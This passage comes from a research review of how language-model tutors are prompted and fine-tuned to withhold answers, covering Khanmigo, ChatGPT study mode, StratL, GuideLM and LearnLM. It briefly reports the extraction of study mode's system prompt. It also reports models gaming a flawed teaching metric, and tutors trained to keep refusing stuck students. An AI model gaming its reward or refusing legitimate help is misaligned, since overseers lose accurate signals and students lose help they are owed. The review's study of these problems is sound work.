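If this share halved while p fell by 85.5%, p must have started at about 6% and ended at about 1%. On that estimate, even the older tutor withheld the final answer in more than 90% of conversations, although its context contained much of the solution. The 1% is especially uncertain, because at that level most of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

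The result suggests that the immediate context is one cause of answer-giving, since the tutor's model and main instructions stayed the same. Cutting the checker's output to under 50 words did not significantly reduce giveaways, so length alone was probably not the problem. Having the correct answer in the context was probably not enough to cause giveaways either. Khan Academy's set of past giveaways shows that the tutor's system prompt had included the answer, and the paper does not mention removing it.

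That leaves the unfinished steps and the guidance. Udeshi and colleagues believe that the guidance influenced the replies too much and diluted the main system prompt. But a model with "next, factor the left side into (w + 8)(w − 5)" in its context might repeat it even if it weren't labeled as guidance. The experiment removed the steps and the guidance together. Giving the tutor the remaining steps without advice, or advice without the steps, would separate the two explanations.

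The mastery test is harder to explain. Khan Academy told the tutor how well the student knew the skill, on a scale from unfamiliar to mastered, and added only the instruction "Please tailor your tutoring style." Giveaways fell by more than half, although the new text did not mention withholding answers. The information may have made the model treat the user more as a learner, but nobody tested this. The result does show that extra context can reduce answer-giving as well as cause it.

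Changing the model had the largest effect. GPT-4.1 gave away far fewer answers than GPT-4o, even though the prompt was written for GPT-4o, because Khan Academy compares new models without first adapting the prompt to them. The instruction-following account predicts this result if GPT-4.1 follows system prompts more closely than GPT-4o, but the experiment did not measure that separately.

Following instructions does not by itself make a model a good tutor, however. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested models on 75 situations from a conventional tutoring program, removing one piece of context at a time to see whether the reply changed. GPT-4o followed instructions reliably but tended to give feedback that was too direct. The much smaller Llama 3 8B had trouble following instructions, including those about format, yet scored higher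 on teaching quality, as judged by a classifier built for training tutors.

Withholding more answers did not noticeably help Khan Academy's students with the next problem. The company's main measure of learning in exercises is how often a student gets the next problem right without help. This rate did not change significantly when Khan Academy limited the checker or moved the tutor to GPT-4.1. It rose by 2.7% in the prerequisites test, where the tutor told students more. For example, one student stuck on multiplying two-digit numbers received a complete worked solution to 23 × 14 before returning to their own problem. The measure is short-term, and later trials with students are better evidence about learning.

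Limiting the checker also lowered cognitive engagement, a measure of how far students reason instead of passively asking for answers, by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues think students who no longer received the answer sent more messages asking for it. Khan Academy left this drop out of its blog post, which lists the quality checks for this group of tests as steady. Some of the reduction in giveaways wore off because students found new ways to get the answer.

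### Study mode

OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT's study mode, released in July 2025, which users can switch on or off at any point in a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) attributes study mode's behaviour to custom system instructions written with teachers, scientists and experts on pedagogy.

On the day study mode launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published what appear to be its instructions in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*. He had asked ChatGPT for them in several ways and received the same text each time, so ChatGPT probably didn't make them up. The instructions require the model to find out the user's goals and level, build on what they know, and use questions, hints and small steps. The strongest rule, in capitals, is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM."

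Study mode's rule is looser than Khanmigo Lite's. It requires a mix of explanations, questions and activities, and OpenAI designed study mode for college students, who may want a concept explained as often as they want help with an exercise. A reply that explains how to factor quadratics in general would follow the instructions, as long as the user still had to factor w² + 3w − 40. Counting explanations as failures would therefore underestimate how well the prompt works.

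OpenAI said it started with a prompt because this let it learn from students' feedback and revise the instructions quickly, and it accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" in return. It planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it knew what worked. Its announcement contains no figures on how often study mode failed.

In March 2026 study mode still ran on custom instructions. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes system instructions as a way to change the model's "default behavior" in natural language. By autumn, according to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the mode worked with every ChatGPT model. OpenAI warns there that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and suggests that the user then ask for hints. It does not say on that page whether it has carried out the planned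 training. Study mode is still separate, which suggests that ordinary ChatGPT still answers by default, but a model trained to tutor only when the mode is on would look the same to a user.

OpenAI has since changed when the study mode instructions apply. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, released in August. This version tries to detect when a teenager is taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirects them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set hours when new conversations start in study mode. By October, this version was the default for accounts OpenAI had identified as belonging to under-18s, according to the company's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*.

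Some universities and schools with ChatGPT Edu can make study mode compulsory. The requirement does not cover custom GPTs or Projects, which are other ways of using ChatGPT, so a determined student can get around it without having to get the tutor to give answers. Compulsory study mode changes the product's default for these users, but it is not evidence that the model's own default has changed.

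### Choosing the next move outside the model

*Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring* (Puech, Macina and colleagues, 2024) reports a small controlled comparison that came closer to showing which part of a prompt changes a model's behavior. Khan Academy and OpenAI did not design their products to test this. The researchers wanted GPT-4o to teach by productive failure, in which students try to solve an open-ended problem, and often fail, before anyone teaches them the standard approach. This is a demanding test of withholding answers because the tutor should let students pursue poor solutions as well as good ones.

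Their program, StratL, takes the choice of teaching move away from the model that writes the reply. After each student message, a language model labels the state of the conversation, for instance that the student has made a reasoning error or asked for the solution. A fixed set of rules, drawn up with learning scientists, then picks the tutor's next aims:

next aims = f(previous aims, current state).

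Each aim has a short piece of prompt text, such as an instruction to give a hint or to ask the student to formalise an idea. GPT-4o receives that text with the conversation, the problem and its solution, and writes the reply.

Puech and colleagues compared StratL with three simpler versions. The first had only the basic tutor prompt. The second added the same aim at every turn, to ask the student for the next step. In the third, a language model chose the aims instead of the fixed rules. GPT-4 played the student in three conversations for each version on each of two problems. One problem was about measuring how consistently footballers perform, and the other was about sharing voting seats fairly between states. The researchers scored the tutor out of four, giving one point for each key reasoning step that the student found without the tutor revealing it or hinting directly at it. On the footballer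 problem, they also counted the different methods the student tried.

| Version | Methods tried (football) | Steps found by student (football) | Steps found by student (seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratL | 2.34 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Basic tutor prompt | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Same aim every turn | 1.34 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Language model chooses aims | 1.34 | 3.67 | 3.11 |

The third row is the most relevant to how fixed the default is. Repeating a single unchanging instruction at every turn was enough for full marks on both problems, even though the solution was in the model's context throughout, so withholding it did not require a plan. The plan seems to have helped with the harder task of getting students to explore several methods, but with three conversations in each cell, the difference could easily be chance. The simulated student also makes withholding look easier than it is, because GPT-4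 can usually find the next step when asked.

Seventeen ninth-grade students in Singapore then each had 15 minutes to work on one problem with either StratL or the basic prompt. StratL scored higher on both problems, but the difference was significant only for the football problem (p = 0.046). On that problem, students using StratL tried 2.6 methods on average, while those using the basic prompt tried no more than one (p = 0.05). These results are encouraging but uncertain, because only nine students worked on the football problem.

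The students who explored more did not seem to appreciate it. On the football problem, they rated StratL's helpfulness at 1.2 out of 3, against 2.0 for the basic prompt. On the other problem, the ratings were nearly equal. One student complained that the tutor kept asking them to check an answer that was already correct. This happened because the conversation had been mislabelled, and it shows that a wrong plan can make a tutor unhelpful in ways a plain prompt would not.

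Puech and colleagues blame the default of giving answers on preference training. Training on the football ratings could have this effect, because it would favour the version that gave more away. But their experiment tests a remedy for the default and does not establish its cause, because the researchers did not train a model on such ratings or compare models from before and after preference training.

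### An ability that was already there

In all of these cases, the model could already ask a question instead of giving an answer before anyone wrote the tutoring prompt. The same GPT-4 that solved problems for ChatGPT users guided Khan Academy's students, and ChatGPT users can switch between the two behaviours mid-conversation. A few sentences of instruction can therefore switch off the default of giving answers.

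That makes a simple version of the imitation account hard to defend for GPT-4 and its successors. If the model gave answers only because it had rarely seen tutoring, a three-sentence prompt would not have made it a passable tutor. Imitation may still explain why it gives answers without such a prompt.

Withholding answers is also not enough to teach well. Puech and colleagues' constant instruction kept the model from ever giving the answer but produced little exploration. Khan Academy greatly reduced how often its tutor gave answers away, yet students did no better on the next problem. Prompting has not reliably made tutors behave consistently from one conversation to the next, a weakness OpenAI acknowledged when it said it would train the behaviour into its models.

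## Supervised fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues

OpenAI plans to train study mode's behaviour into its models. University researchers have been trying a simple version of this since 2023, fine-tuning models on examples of good tutoring. This can give a model abilities that no prompt could draw out, but it can also damage abilities the model already had.

### Imitating the next turn

SFT turns a tutoring transcript into a series of prediction exercises. The model receives the conversation up to some point and predicts the tutor's next turn word by word. Training minimises

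loss = −Σ log p(wₙ | conversation so far, w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words the tutor actually wrote. The loss is low when the model gives those words a high probability.

Suppose the tutor in a transcript about the garden problem writes "What could we call the width?" Training makes that sentence more likely at that point. A different question might help the student just as much, but the model gets little credit for it. The loss covers only the words of the tutor's turn, so the question counts the same whether the student went on to solve the equation or gave up.

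Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, argue that this limits a model's ability to plan across several turns. They also point out that the model learns from a fixed set of conversations and not from its own. The earlier tutor turns in a good transcript are all competent, so a deployed model that has given away that the width is 5 metres has to continue a conversation unlike those it trained on.

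### Teachers with simulated students

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) built *MathDial* by having 91 people with teaching experience tutor a language model that played the student. For each school maths problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions from ChatGPT and gave the simulated student the most common wrong one. Before writing each message, the teacher had to choose a type of move, such as focusing the student on the next step or telling them part of the answer. The teachers reported clearing up the student's confusion in almost 89% of the 2,861 conversations, though in about 14% they did so by revealing most of the answer. They told students more as conversations went on, so the data also contain examples of tutors giving in.

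The researchers fine-tuned several small models on these conversations and compared them with ChatGPT prompted to act as a teacher. Experts rated single replies, only 50 each, and found that ChatGPT revealed the solution in 66% of them and gave incorrect feedback in 59%. In whole conversations with a simulated student, ChatGPT stated the final answer in about a third of cases.

| Tutor (first ten turns) | Student reached the answer | Tutor told the answer first |
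|---|---|---|
| "What is the next step?" every time | 25% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 53% | 32% |
| Flan-T5 (780 million parameters) after SFT | 39% | 4% |
| Human teachers in the dataset | 82% | 4% |

The fine-tuned model gave away the answer exactly as often as the teachers it imitated, but its students succeeded less than half as often as the teachers' students. One would expect this if SFT teaches the form of guidance better than its substance.

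ChatGPT's higher success rate is hard to interpret because a student could succeed by repeating an answer the tutor had just given. If every conversation in which the tutor gave the answer counts as a failure, ChatGPT's success rate falls to 21% and Flan-T5's to 35%.

*MathDial* shows that a model trained on examples can withhold a solution that is in its context, since Flan-T5 received the worked solution along with the conversation. It doesn't show that SFT removed the direct-help default, because it compares two different models. Flan-T5 was instruction-tuned but had never been a chat assistant like ChatGPT, and Macina and colleagues did not test it as a tutor before fine-tuning.

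### A larger synthetic dataset

In *SocraticLM* (2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues did compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. They replaced the human teachers with GPT-4, which played three parts. A "Teacher" worked through a list of guiding questions, a "Student" imitated one of six kinds of learner, and a "Dean" checked each of the Teacher's messages and could rewrite it. In one example, a reader read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, but the Student thinks she read 12 today. The Teacher asks for 12 times 2. The Dean objects that this doesn't point out the mistake, and changes the question to how many pages she read today.

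This pipeline produced about 35,000 conversations, and the researchers added 22,000 single exchanges for situations such as wrong answers and irrelevant questions. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and left the guiding questions out of its instructions so that it could not copy them.

Ten annotators then compared the model's replies with GPT-4's in 1,000 test situations, without knowing which was which. The score was

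½ × (1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons),

so a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.5. ChatGLM3-6B scored 0.11 before fine-tuning and 0.62 after. The share of students' wrong answers it recognised as wrong rose from 18% to 83%. The test situations came from the same pipeline as the training data, which favours the fine-tuned model, and each test covered a single reply. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. SFT can turn a poor tutor into one whose individual replies people prefer to GPT-4's.

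### GuideLM and the cost in accuracy

The clearest account of the drawbacks such training can have comes from a study with a much smaller dataset. The Debugging C Compiler, a tool for beginners in programming, uses OpenAI models to explain error messages. Its developers had found that the models gave complete solutions in 48% of cases despite an instruction not to. Ross, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education*, tried to fix this by fine-tuning on answers that teaching assistants had written on a university's course forums.

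Five senior teaching assistants each reviewed 500 question-and-answer pairs. They kept 528 pairs in total and rejected 53% of the sample because the answers were wrong or otherwise unsuitable. Ross and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 528 pairs, for about $250, and called the results GuideLM and GuideLM-mini. Each pair contained a single answer, so the training data had no examples of how a tutoring conversation develops.

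In the test, the original and fine-tuned models all received a beginner's program, an error and an instruction not to fix the program or give code, so the results show what SFT adds to a tutoring prompt. Three academics judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how the share of replies with each property changed after fine-tuning, in percentage points. Compile-time errors stop a program from being built, and run-time errors occur while it runs.

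| Property of the reply | GPT-4o, compile-time | GPT-4o, run-time | Mini, compile-time | Mini, run-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhelpful | −4.8 | −12.7 | −31.7 | −16.2 |
| Socratic guidance | +5.5 | +10.6 | +10.3 | +25.4 |
| Economy of words | +57.2 | +58.4 | +56.6 | +59.2 |
| Complete explanation | −17.9 | −33.8 | −28.3 | −45.8 |
| Contains inaccurate information | +19.3 | +25.4 | +28.3 | +30.3 |
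| Conceptually accurate | −9.0 | −18.3 | −13.8 | −19.7 |
| Addresses the actual error | −8.3 | −15.5 | −10.3 | −19.0 |
| Gives advice that would work | −11.0 | −21.8 | −20.0 | −31.7 |
| Suits a beginner | −11.0 | −14.1 | −13.1 | −17.6 |

The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look better than it was. The fall of "up to 31.7%" in overhelpfulness occurred only in the smaller model, on compile-time errors. GPT-4o's overhelpfulness fell by 4.8 points on compile-time errors and 12.7 on run-time errors. The gains of 8% in Socratic guidance and 58% in economy of words are averages for GPT-4o. Completeness fell by 18 to 46 points and inaccuracies rose by 19 to 30, close to the rounded ranges in the paper's text. The percentages match whole numbers of replies if the test set had about 145 compile-time and 142 run-time errors, rather than the 200 of each that the paper describes. If so, the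 4.8-point fall in overhelpfulness amounts to seven replies, which could easily be chance.

The models learned brevity best. Some of the lost completeness is intended, since a tutor should withhold the fix. But withholding the fix can't explain the inaccuracies, and a shorter reply has fewer places for an error. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o does no hidden reasoning before it replies, so a model that has learned to answer in two sentences has less room to find the bug before commenting on it. Ross and colleagues did not test this.

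The academics still preferred the fine-tuned models, ranking GuideLM first among the four for 44.6% of compile-time errors and 32.6% of run-time errors. A hint that points to the wrong line may be a bigger problem for beginners, who are least able to notice the mistake.

### Real students instead of pretend ones

*MathDial* and *SocraticLM* both relied on simulated students. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) argue that simulated students make poor training data, whether people or models play them. Someone paid to play a student already knows how to solve w² + 3w − 40 = 0 and has to guess what would confuse a beginner. They also have no project to finish and no relationship with the tutor to build on. Google's LearnLM team had found its own recordings of paid role-play too noisy to train on. Perczel and colleagues add that even testers who knew the subject, including themselves,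 played students unconvincingly.

The comparison between simulated and real students covers only students played by models. When Gemini 2.0 Flash played a student talking to GPT-4, it wrote 66 words per turn and asked 1.9 questions. Real students talking to GPT-4 wrote about 26 words and asked 0.4. A tutor trained on such simulated students would learn from dialogues in which students write much more and ask far more questions than real ones do.

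Their own data come from Polygence, a company that pairs students with expert mentors for projects that usually last four to six months. The company holds more than 100,000 hours of tutoring in over 150 subjects. A language model cleaned the transcripts, removing interjections like "uh-huh" and the tutors' personal anecdotes.

Perczel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tutors' side of these sessions. To test the resulting tutors, they fine-tuned another model on the students' side and had it talk with them. The simulated students' share of the words roughly doubled, the conversations lasted about 50% more turns, and the tutors' turns became shorter. In turns that contained a question, the fine-tuned tutors asked one or two, close to the human tutors' average of 1.5. Most untuned models asked three or four, though the version of GPT-4o used for fine-tuning already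 averaged 1.3. The fine-tuned tutors also found out more about a student's background, but this took much longer to train than the changes in style.

None of the six measures records whether the tutor gave away an answer, and the tests did not cover accuracy in the subject. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt with the right rules could score well on every measure, so the results don't show that fine-tuning was necessary. Two of the three authors run Polygence, so they have an interest in showing that its data are valuable. The study provides good evidence that SFT can bring a model's conversational habits closer to those of real tutors, but little evidence about the direct-help default.

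### Do answering and tutoring compete?

GuideLM's errors could mean that answering and tutoring conflict, so that improving a model at one makes it worse at the other. The errors could also come from training on only 528 short forum answers, if any dataset that small and narrow damages skills it doesn't exercise. Ross and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

*SocraticLM* provides the most direct test. Liu and colleagues measured teaching quality and accuracy on two sets of school maths problems, GSM8K and the easier MAWPS, after different kinds of training.

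| Training of ChatGLM3-6B | Teaching score | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.11 | 62.4% | 79.8% |
| Tutoring dialogues only | 0.58 | 31.2% | 70.1% |
| Dialogues and problems mixed together | 0.54 | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Dialogues, then problems, without separate instructions | 0.02 | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| Dialogues, then problems, with separate instructions | 0.62 | 60.6% | 81.4% |

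Training on dialogues alone halved the model's accuracy on GSM8K, even though many of the dialogues were about GSM8K problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a disturbance of the parameters. But a reply that asks the student for the first step instead of giving a number also counts as wrong on an accuracy test, so some of the drop may come from the model tutoring when it should have answered.

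A second round of training on ordinary problem-solving, with about a tenth as much data, restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The model's teaching score also rose slightly, though it should have fallen if the two skills were competing for the same capacity. The extra problems came from the same collections as the test problems, so the model may have recovered less on other kinds of maths.

The fourth row suggests a different kind of conflict, since the model both tutored and solved problems badly without separate instructions for each task. A student's maths problem can call for either a solution or a question, and training that rewards both in the same context gives the model conflicting signals. A separate instruction for each task removes the conflict, much as a system prompt does in a commercial model.

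Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used several methods to train one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor. After SFT on tutoring conversations that other models had approved, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on GSM8K and from 75.4% to 66.0% on the harder MATH500. A version trained with RL lost only 0.7 and 1.8 points, although it was the better tutor on most of their measures. This suggests that learning to tutor does not in itself weaken a model's mathematics. But the researchers' conclusion that RL causes no degradation is too strong, because on a separate benchmark the original model solved 87% of problems, while two other RL versions solved 79% and 83% and the SFT version solved 77%.

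The SFT version also became much worse at judging whether a student's solution was correct, with its score falling from 0.63 to 0.27 (1 is perfect). It got slightly better at locating mistakes. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason for this kind of uneven result. When they left the single exchanges in which students answered correctly out of the training data but kept those with wrong answers, their model recognised only 58% of correct answers, down from 98%, because it had learned to predict mistakes. The unbalanced dataset caused this damage, and better examples of tutoring would fix it.

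Results from 2026 mostly support the same conclusion. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 150,000 dialogues that combine guidance with follow-up problems, error analysis and practice exercises. Models fine-tuned on it improved substantially on a benchmark that covers both teaching and problem-solving. This is encouraging for broad data, but the dialogues gave the models practice at solving as well as tutoring, so we can't separate the effect of the dataset's size from that of its content.

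*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) shows that narrow training can damage a model's teaching. The researchers asked a model to plan five learning activities for a described student and scored each choice against rules drawn from learning theory. They then fine-tuned an open model to correct the lowest-scoring plans. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, but trained educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Because the metric scored every choice separately, a plan scored highest by repeating the top-scoring choice in all five activities, and the model learned to do this. The researchers traced the change mainly to the model's last layer, where it had memorised strings from its training data. Competition between teaching and answering cannot explain this failure, because the teaching got worse. However, the training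 targets came from a flawed metric, so this is a harsher case than imitating good tutors.

The problem also appeared in a small RL experiment. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) rewarded a model for Socratic qualities, and it began to echo the student's words and repeat its questions. Still, the training method seems to matter. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) cites earlier research in which preference training consistently shifted models further towards guidance than SFT did.

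The best recent evidence for competition comes from models trained for something other than tutoring. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tests small models as tutors for block-based programming. A model specialised in writing code did poorly, and gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, kept completing the student's next step despite a prompt to withhold answers. The paper calls this a "helpfulness compulsion" and suggests preference training as a possible cause. But these models differ in many ways besides their training to solve problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

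The evidence favours narrow data over a built-in conflict between the two skills as the explanation. It applies less directly to GuideLM, because the maths tests measure whether a model can still solve a problem when asked, while Ross and colleagues measured errors in the tutoring replies themselves. GuideLM may write C as well as GPT-4o does when someone asks it for code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 528 correct forum answers of the same length that do give the fix would be a cheap control and would help to settle the matter. If the resulting model's replies contained as many new errors as GuideLM's, withholding the answer would not be the cause.

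## How LearnLM was trained to follow teaching instructions

Google first built a tutor much as the university researchers did, by giving a finished chat model another round of SFT. Seven months later, it switched to training Gemini to teach in whatever way the system prompt describes, and to keep answering normally when no such prompt is present. Google has since made this approach part of the training of its main models. The approach is designed to let a system prompt switch off the default of helping directly, without removing that default.

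### LearnLM-Tutor

Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues introduced the first version of LearnLM, called LearnLM-Tutor, in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (May 2024). They had tried prompting before fine-tuning. Prompts worked for simple requests, such as asking which school year the student was in and choosing vocabulary to match, but were unreliable for most of what good tutors do. A tutoring prompt has to spell out what the tutor should do, when to do it and what the exceptions are, and the researchers found most teaching too nuanced for such rules. They compared prompts to the rule-based tutoring programs of earlier decades, which had the same weakness.

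Jurenka and colleagues also thought that a prompt could only partly override habits ingrained in earlier training. They blamed answer-giving on developers optimising models to be as helpful as possible, ideally in a single reply, and added that good teaching is rare in the internet text from which models first learn. This explanation combines the preference-feedback and imitation accounts. But their evidence comes from other researchers' reports on prompted tutors. Those researchers did not compare a model at different stages of training, so their reports are better evidence that prompted tutors gave answers away than of why they did. Jurenka and colleagues also warned that models were getting better at following prompts and that some of these findings might already be out of date.

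Google trained five successive versions of the tutor, the first four on PaLM 2, an older model, and the last, LearnLM-Tutor, on Gemini 1.0 Pro after its normal SFT and RLHF. The fourth version far outperformed PaLM 2 on many measures. LearnLM-Tutor was trained on nearly the same data as the fourth, but its lead over a prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller. This would be expected if a better model gets more out of a tutoring prompt and leaves less for fine-tuning to add.

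Most of the training conversations came from language models. In one set, models played both tutor and student. In another, each tutor turn was the next step of a human-written solution to a school maths problem, rephrased as a question. Teachers also wrote a small number of exemplary conversations, with some help from AI. The researchers found that the teachers' conversations mainly taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the model-generated ones taught more of the substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake.

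Teachers then compared LearnLM-Tutor with the prompted Gemini 1.0 side by side. They preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five broad questions and had no preference on the fifth, accuracy. On a more detailed rubric, LearnLM-Tutor was significantly better only at asking questions where appropriate and at giving students openings to engage, which is fairly good evidence that it asked more. It also scored higher for not giving answers away too quickly, but that difference was not significant, so the evidence that it answered less is weak.

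Even the good evidence doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Gemini and LearnLM-Tutor had different prompts. Gemini received a published tutoring prompt by Ethan and Lilach Mollick, while LearnLM-Tutor received one that Google wrote to go with its training data.

LearnLM-Tutor avoided the large loss of accuracy seen in GuideLM. Raters could fully verify the facts in 93% of its replies, compared with 96% for the prompted Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance. It also matched Gemini on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

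LearnLM-Tutor did not withhold answers more partly because the researchers had steered it away from doing so. Earlier versions asked unnecessary questions, which slowed learners down and frustrated them. Teachers rated LearnLM-Tutor worse than its predecessors at not giving answers away too quickly, but significantly better at asking questions when appropriate.

Fine-tuning also taught early versions to praise harmful questions before declining to answer them, because the training conversations contained many turns in which the tutor welcomed a student's question. The first version did this in 73% of cases in an automatic test of such questions. Extra safety training and data filtering reduced the rate to 2% in LearnLM-Tutor.

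### Leaving the choice of teaching to the prompt

After publishing this work, the team heard from schools, education companies and government agencies, and held more than 20 follow-up interviews. *LearnLM*, their December 2024 report, concluded that nobody could define ideal tutoring for every age, subject, culture and product. For example, staff at Arizona State University, who had tried LearnLM-Tutor in a programming course, wanted it to offer pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) or point to course resources when a student asked about a quiz question. Another teacher might think pseudocode gives away most of the answer.

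Developers most often wanted a model that followed their instructions even when a student tried to get round them. Fine-tuning a separate model for each developer would have been expensive, and each model would have fallen behind as the underlying models improved. Perczel and colleagues, who instead trained on recordings of real tutoring, describe LearnLM's move to instruction following as letting teachers and developers decide how the model should behave.

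Google calls its new approach pedagogical instruction following. The aim is for the model to obey whatever teaching behaviour the system prompt describes. Some of these instructions are strict, such as "do not reveal the answer", and others are matters of degree, such as using a motivating tone. The training has three parts:

- **SFT.** Each example conversation opens with a different system prompt, which describes the teaching that the tutor does in that conversation. The model learns to predict the tutor's turns with this description in front of it.
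- **Preference feedback.** The team starts further conversations with system prompts of the same kind and has the model produce replies. Raters label each reply by how well it follows the prompt, and the team trains a reward model on the labels. In RL, the reward model then scores new replies.
- **Co-training.** The team mixes the tutoring data into Gemini's own SFT, reward-model and RL stages. LearnLM-Tutor had received its tutoring data only after Gemini's post-training was over.

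The match between prompt and conversation matters because of how SFT works. Suppose the tutors in half of the training conversations respond to problems like the garden one with a worked example, and those in the other half respond with a question. If every conversation opens with "You are an excellent tutor", the prompt gives no clue to which response is coming. The best prediction is then the same with or without it:

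p(reply | prompt, conversation) = p(reply | conversation).

The model would learn to give each kind of response a probability of about ½, and it would gain nothing by using the prompt. If half the conversations instead open with "Show a worked example first" and the other half with "Ask the student for the equation and never state the dimensions", a model that uses the prompt can predict the right kind of response almost every time. This cuts its loss on that choice from log 2, or about 0.69, to nearly zero, so training strengthens whatever in the model connects the prompt to the reply. The LearnLM team calls vague instructions counterproductive because a model trained with them learns to ignore instructions.

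The same mechanism lets the model learn both answering and tutoring. Gemini's ordinary training data contain many requests like "solve this" followed by a solution, while the tutoring data contain similar requests followed by a hint. A prompt above each tutoring conversation keeps the two sets from conflicting, much as separate instructions did for Liu and colleagues' small model. The model learns to solve the garden problem unless the prompt calls for tutoring, in which case it responds with a question.

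This training should therefore not change the model's default of helping directly. The ordinary data still train the model to give a complete answer when there is no tutoring prompt, and the tutoring data affect how it responds when there is one. If a LearnLM-trained Gemini solves the garden problem for a student who has given it no other context, the training has worked as designed.

The LearnLM team also hoped that co-training would prevent "forgetting". This is plausible, given how much accuracy Liu and colleagues recovered by adding ordinary problems, but the team did not report a comparison with adding the same data after Gemini's post-training.

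### Raters who judge obedience

The LearnLM team found that SFT somewhat improved how well the model followed teaching instructions and that RL was significantly more effective. They give no figures for this and did not evaluate a version trained with SFT alone, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

Their explanation is that preference judgements often capture subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation. Suppose a system prompt forbids stating the garden's dimensions, and a student has reached w² + 3w − 40 = 0. One possible reply is "Which two numbers multiply to −40 and add up to 3?" Another is "If w − 5 = 0, what is w?" Neither states the dimensions, but the second leaves the student almost nothing to do. A rater can mark it down, whereas an SFT dataset would contain only the better reply and give the model no signal that the other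 is a mistake.

If the finding holds, it narrows the claim that preference feedback makes models give answers by default. Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning (RL) on human preferences teaches models to hand over answers, but it also made LearnLM better at following prompts that forbid this. LearnLM's raters judged how well a reply followed a description of teaching, whereas raters of ordinary chats usually judge how good or helpful it is. Any bias towards complete answers would then come from what raters reward rather than from RL itself. The counselling model that learned from psychologists' preferences to ask too many questions is further evidence for this.

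The labels rate how well each reply follows instructions, so they do not record whether the student went on to solve anything. A reply can also score highly by following a bad instruction. For example, if the prompt forbids giving answers under any circumstances, the training favours a tutor that still refuses when the student is completely stuck.

### What the training added to a prompt

To evaluate LearnLM, the team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal, a type of student and a system prompt. In one of them, a programming student pastes in faulty code, asks "Why doesn't this work?" and hopes for a quick fix. The system prompt tells the tutor to guide the student without giving away answers or code, and it includes two threats to fire the tutor.

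People with tutoring experience played the students. Each participant acted out a scenario with LearnLM and with one other model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both models received the same system prompt, learning material and opening message. Each conversation had to contain at least five messages from each side. Other experts then read the two transcripts and used a seven-point scale to rate which tutor was better.

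The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. With about three reviewers for each pair of conversations, the number of assessments makes sense if it counts a reviewer's two individual ratings and one comparison separately, which would mean about 3,400 direct comparisons. The team reports 186 people playing students and 248 reviewers in its overview, but 168 and 228 in its detailed description. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions much.

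| LearnLM compared with | Reviewers' average preference for LearnLM | Preference of experts playing students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | For LearnLM |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | None substantial |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +13% | None substantial |

The percentages measure the average strength of preference, not how often raters preferred LearnLM. If 100% means the strongest preference the scale allows, +13% is about 0.4 of a point on a scale from −3 to +3, with 0 as neutral.

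The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative, because LearnLM was adapted from that model. Both had the same prompts, so the fairly modest +13% estimates what tutoring data added to prompting. This estimate is cleaner than the one for LearnLM-Tutor, which had a different prompt from the model it was compared with. Prompting alone had already helped all the models teach to some extent, since every model received a positive average rating in every category of the teaching rubric.

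Some of the 13% may have other causes. The team based both the training data and the test scenarios on what developers said they needed, so LearnLM had been trained on instructions much like those in the test. LearnLM also wrote about a third more words per turn than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the researchers saw no clear relation between length and perceived quality across the conversations. The LearnLM version tested dated from November 2024, two months after the Gemini version. If Google changed Gemini's general training mixture between the two, that would also contribute to the difference.

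The headline figures also do not measure how often each model gave away the answer. The rubric's item on whether the tutor reveals answers too quickly is just one of 29. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues later measured LearnLM's answer leakage directly, using simulated students.

### The view from the student's chair

The experts who played the students had the same conversations that the reviewers read, yet they showed no substantial preference for LearnLM over Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One participant and about three reviewers judged each pair of conversations, so a small preference was harder to detect among the participants, which may explain part of the difference.

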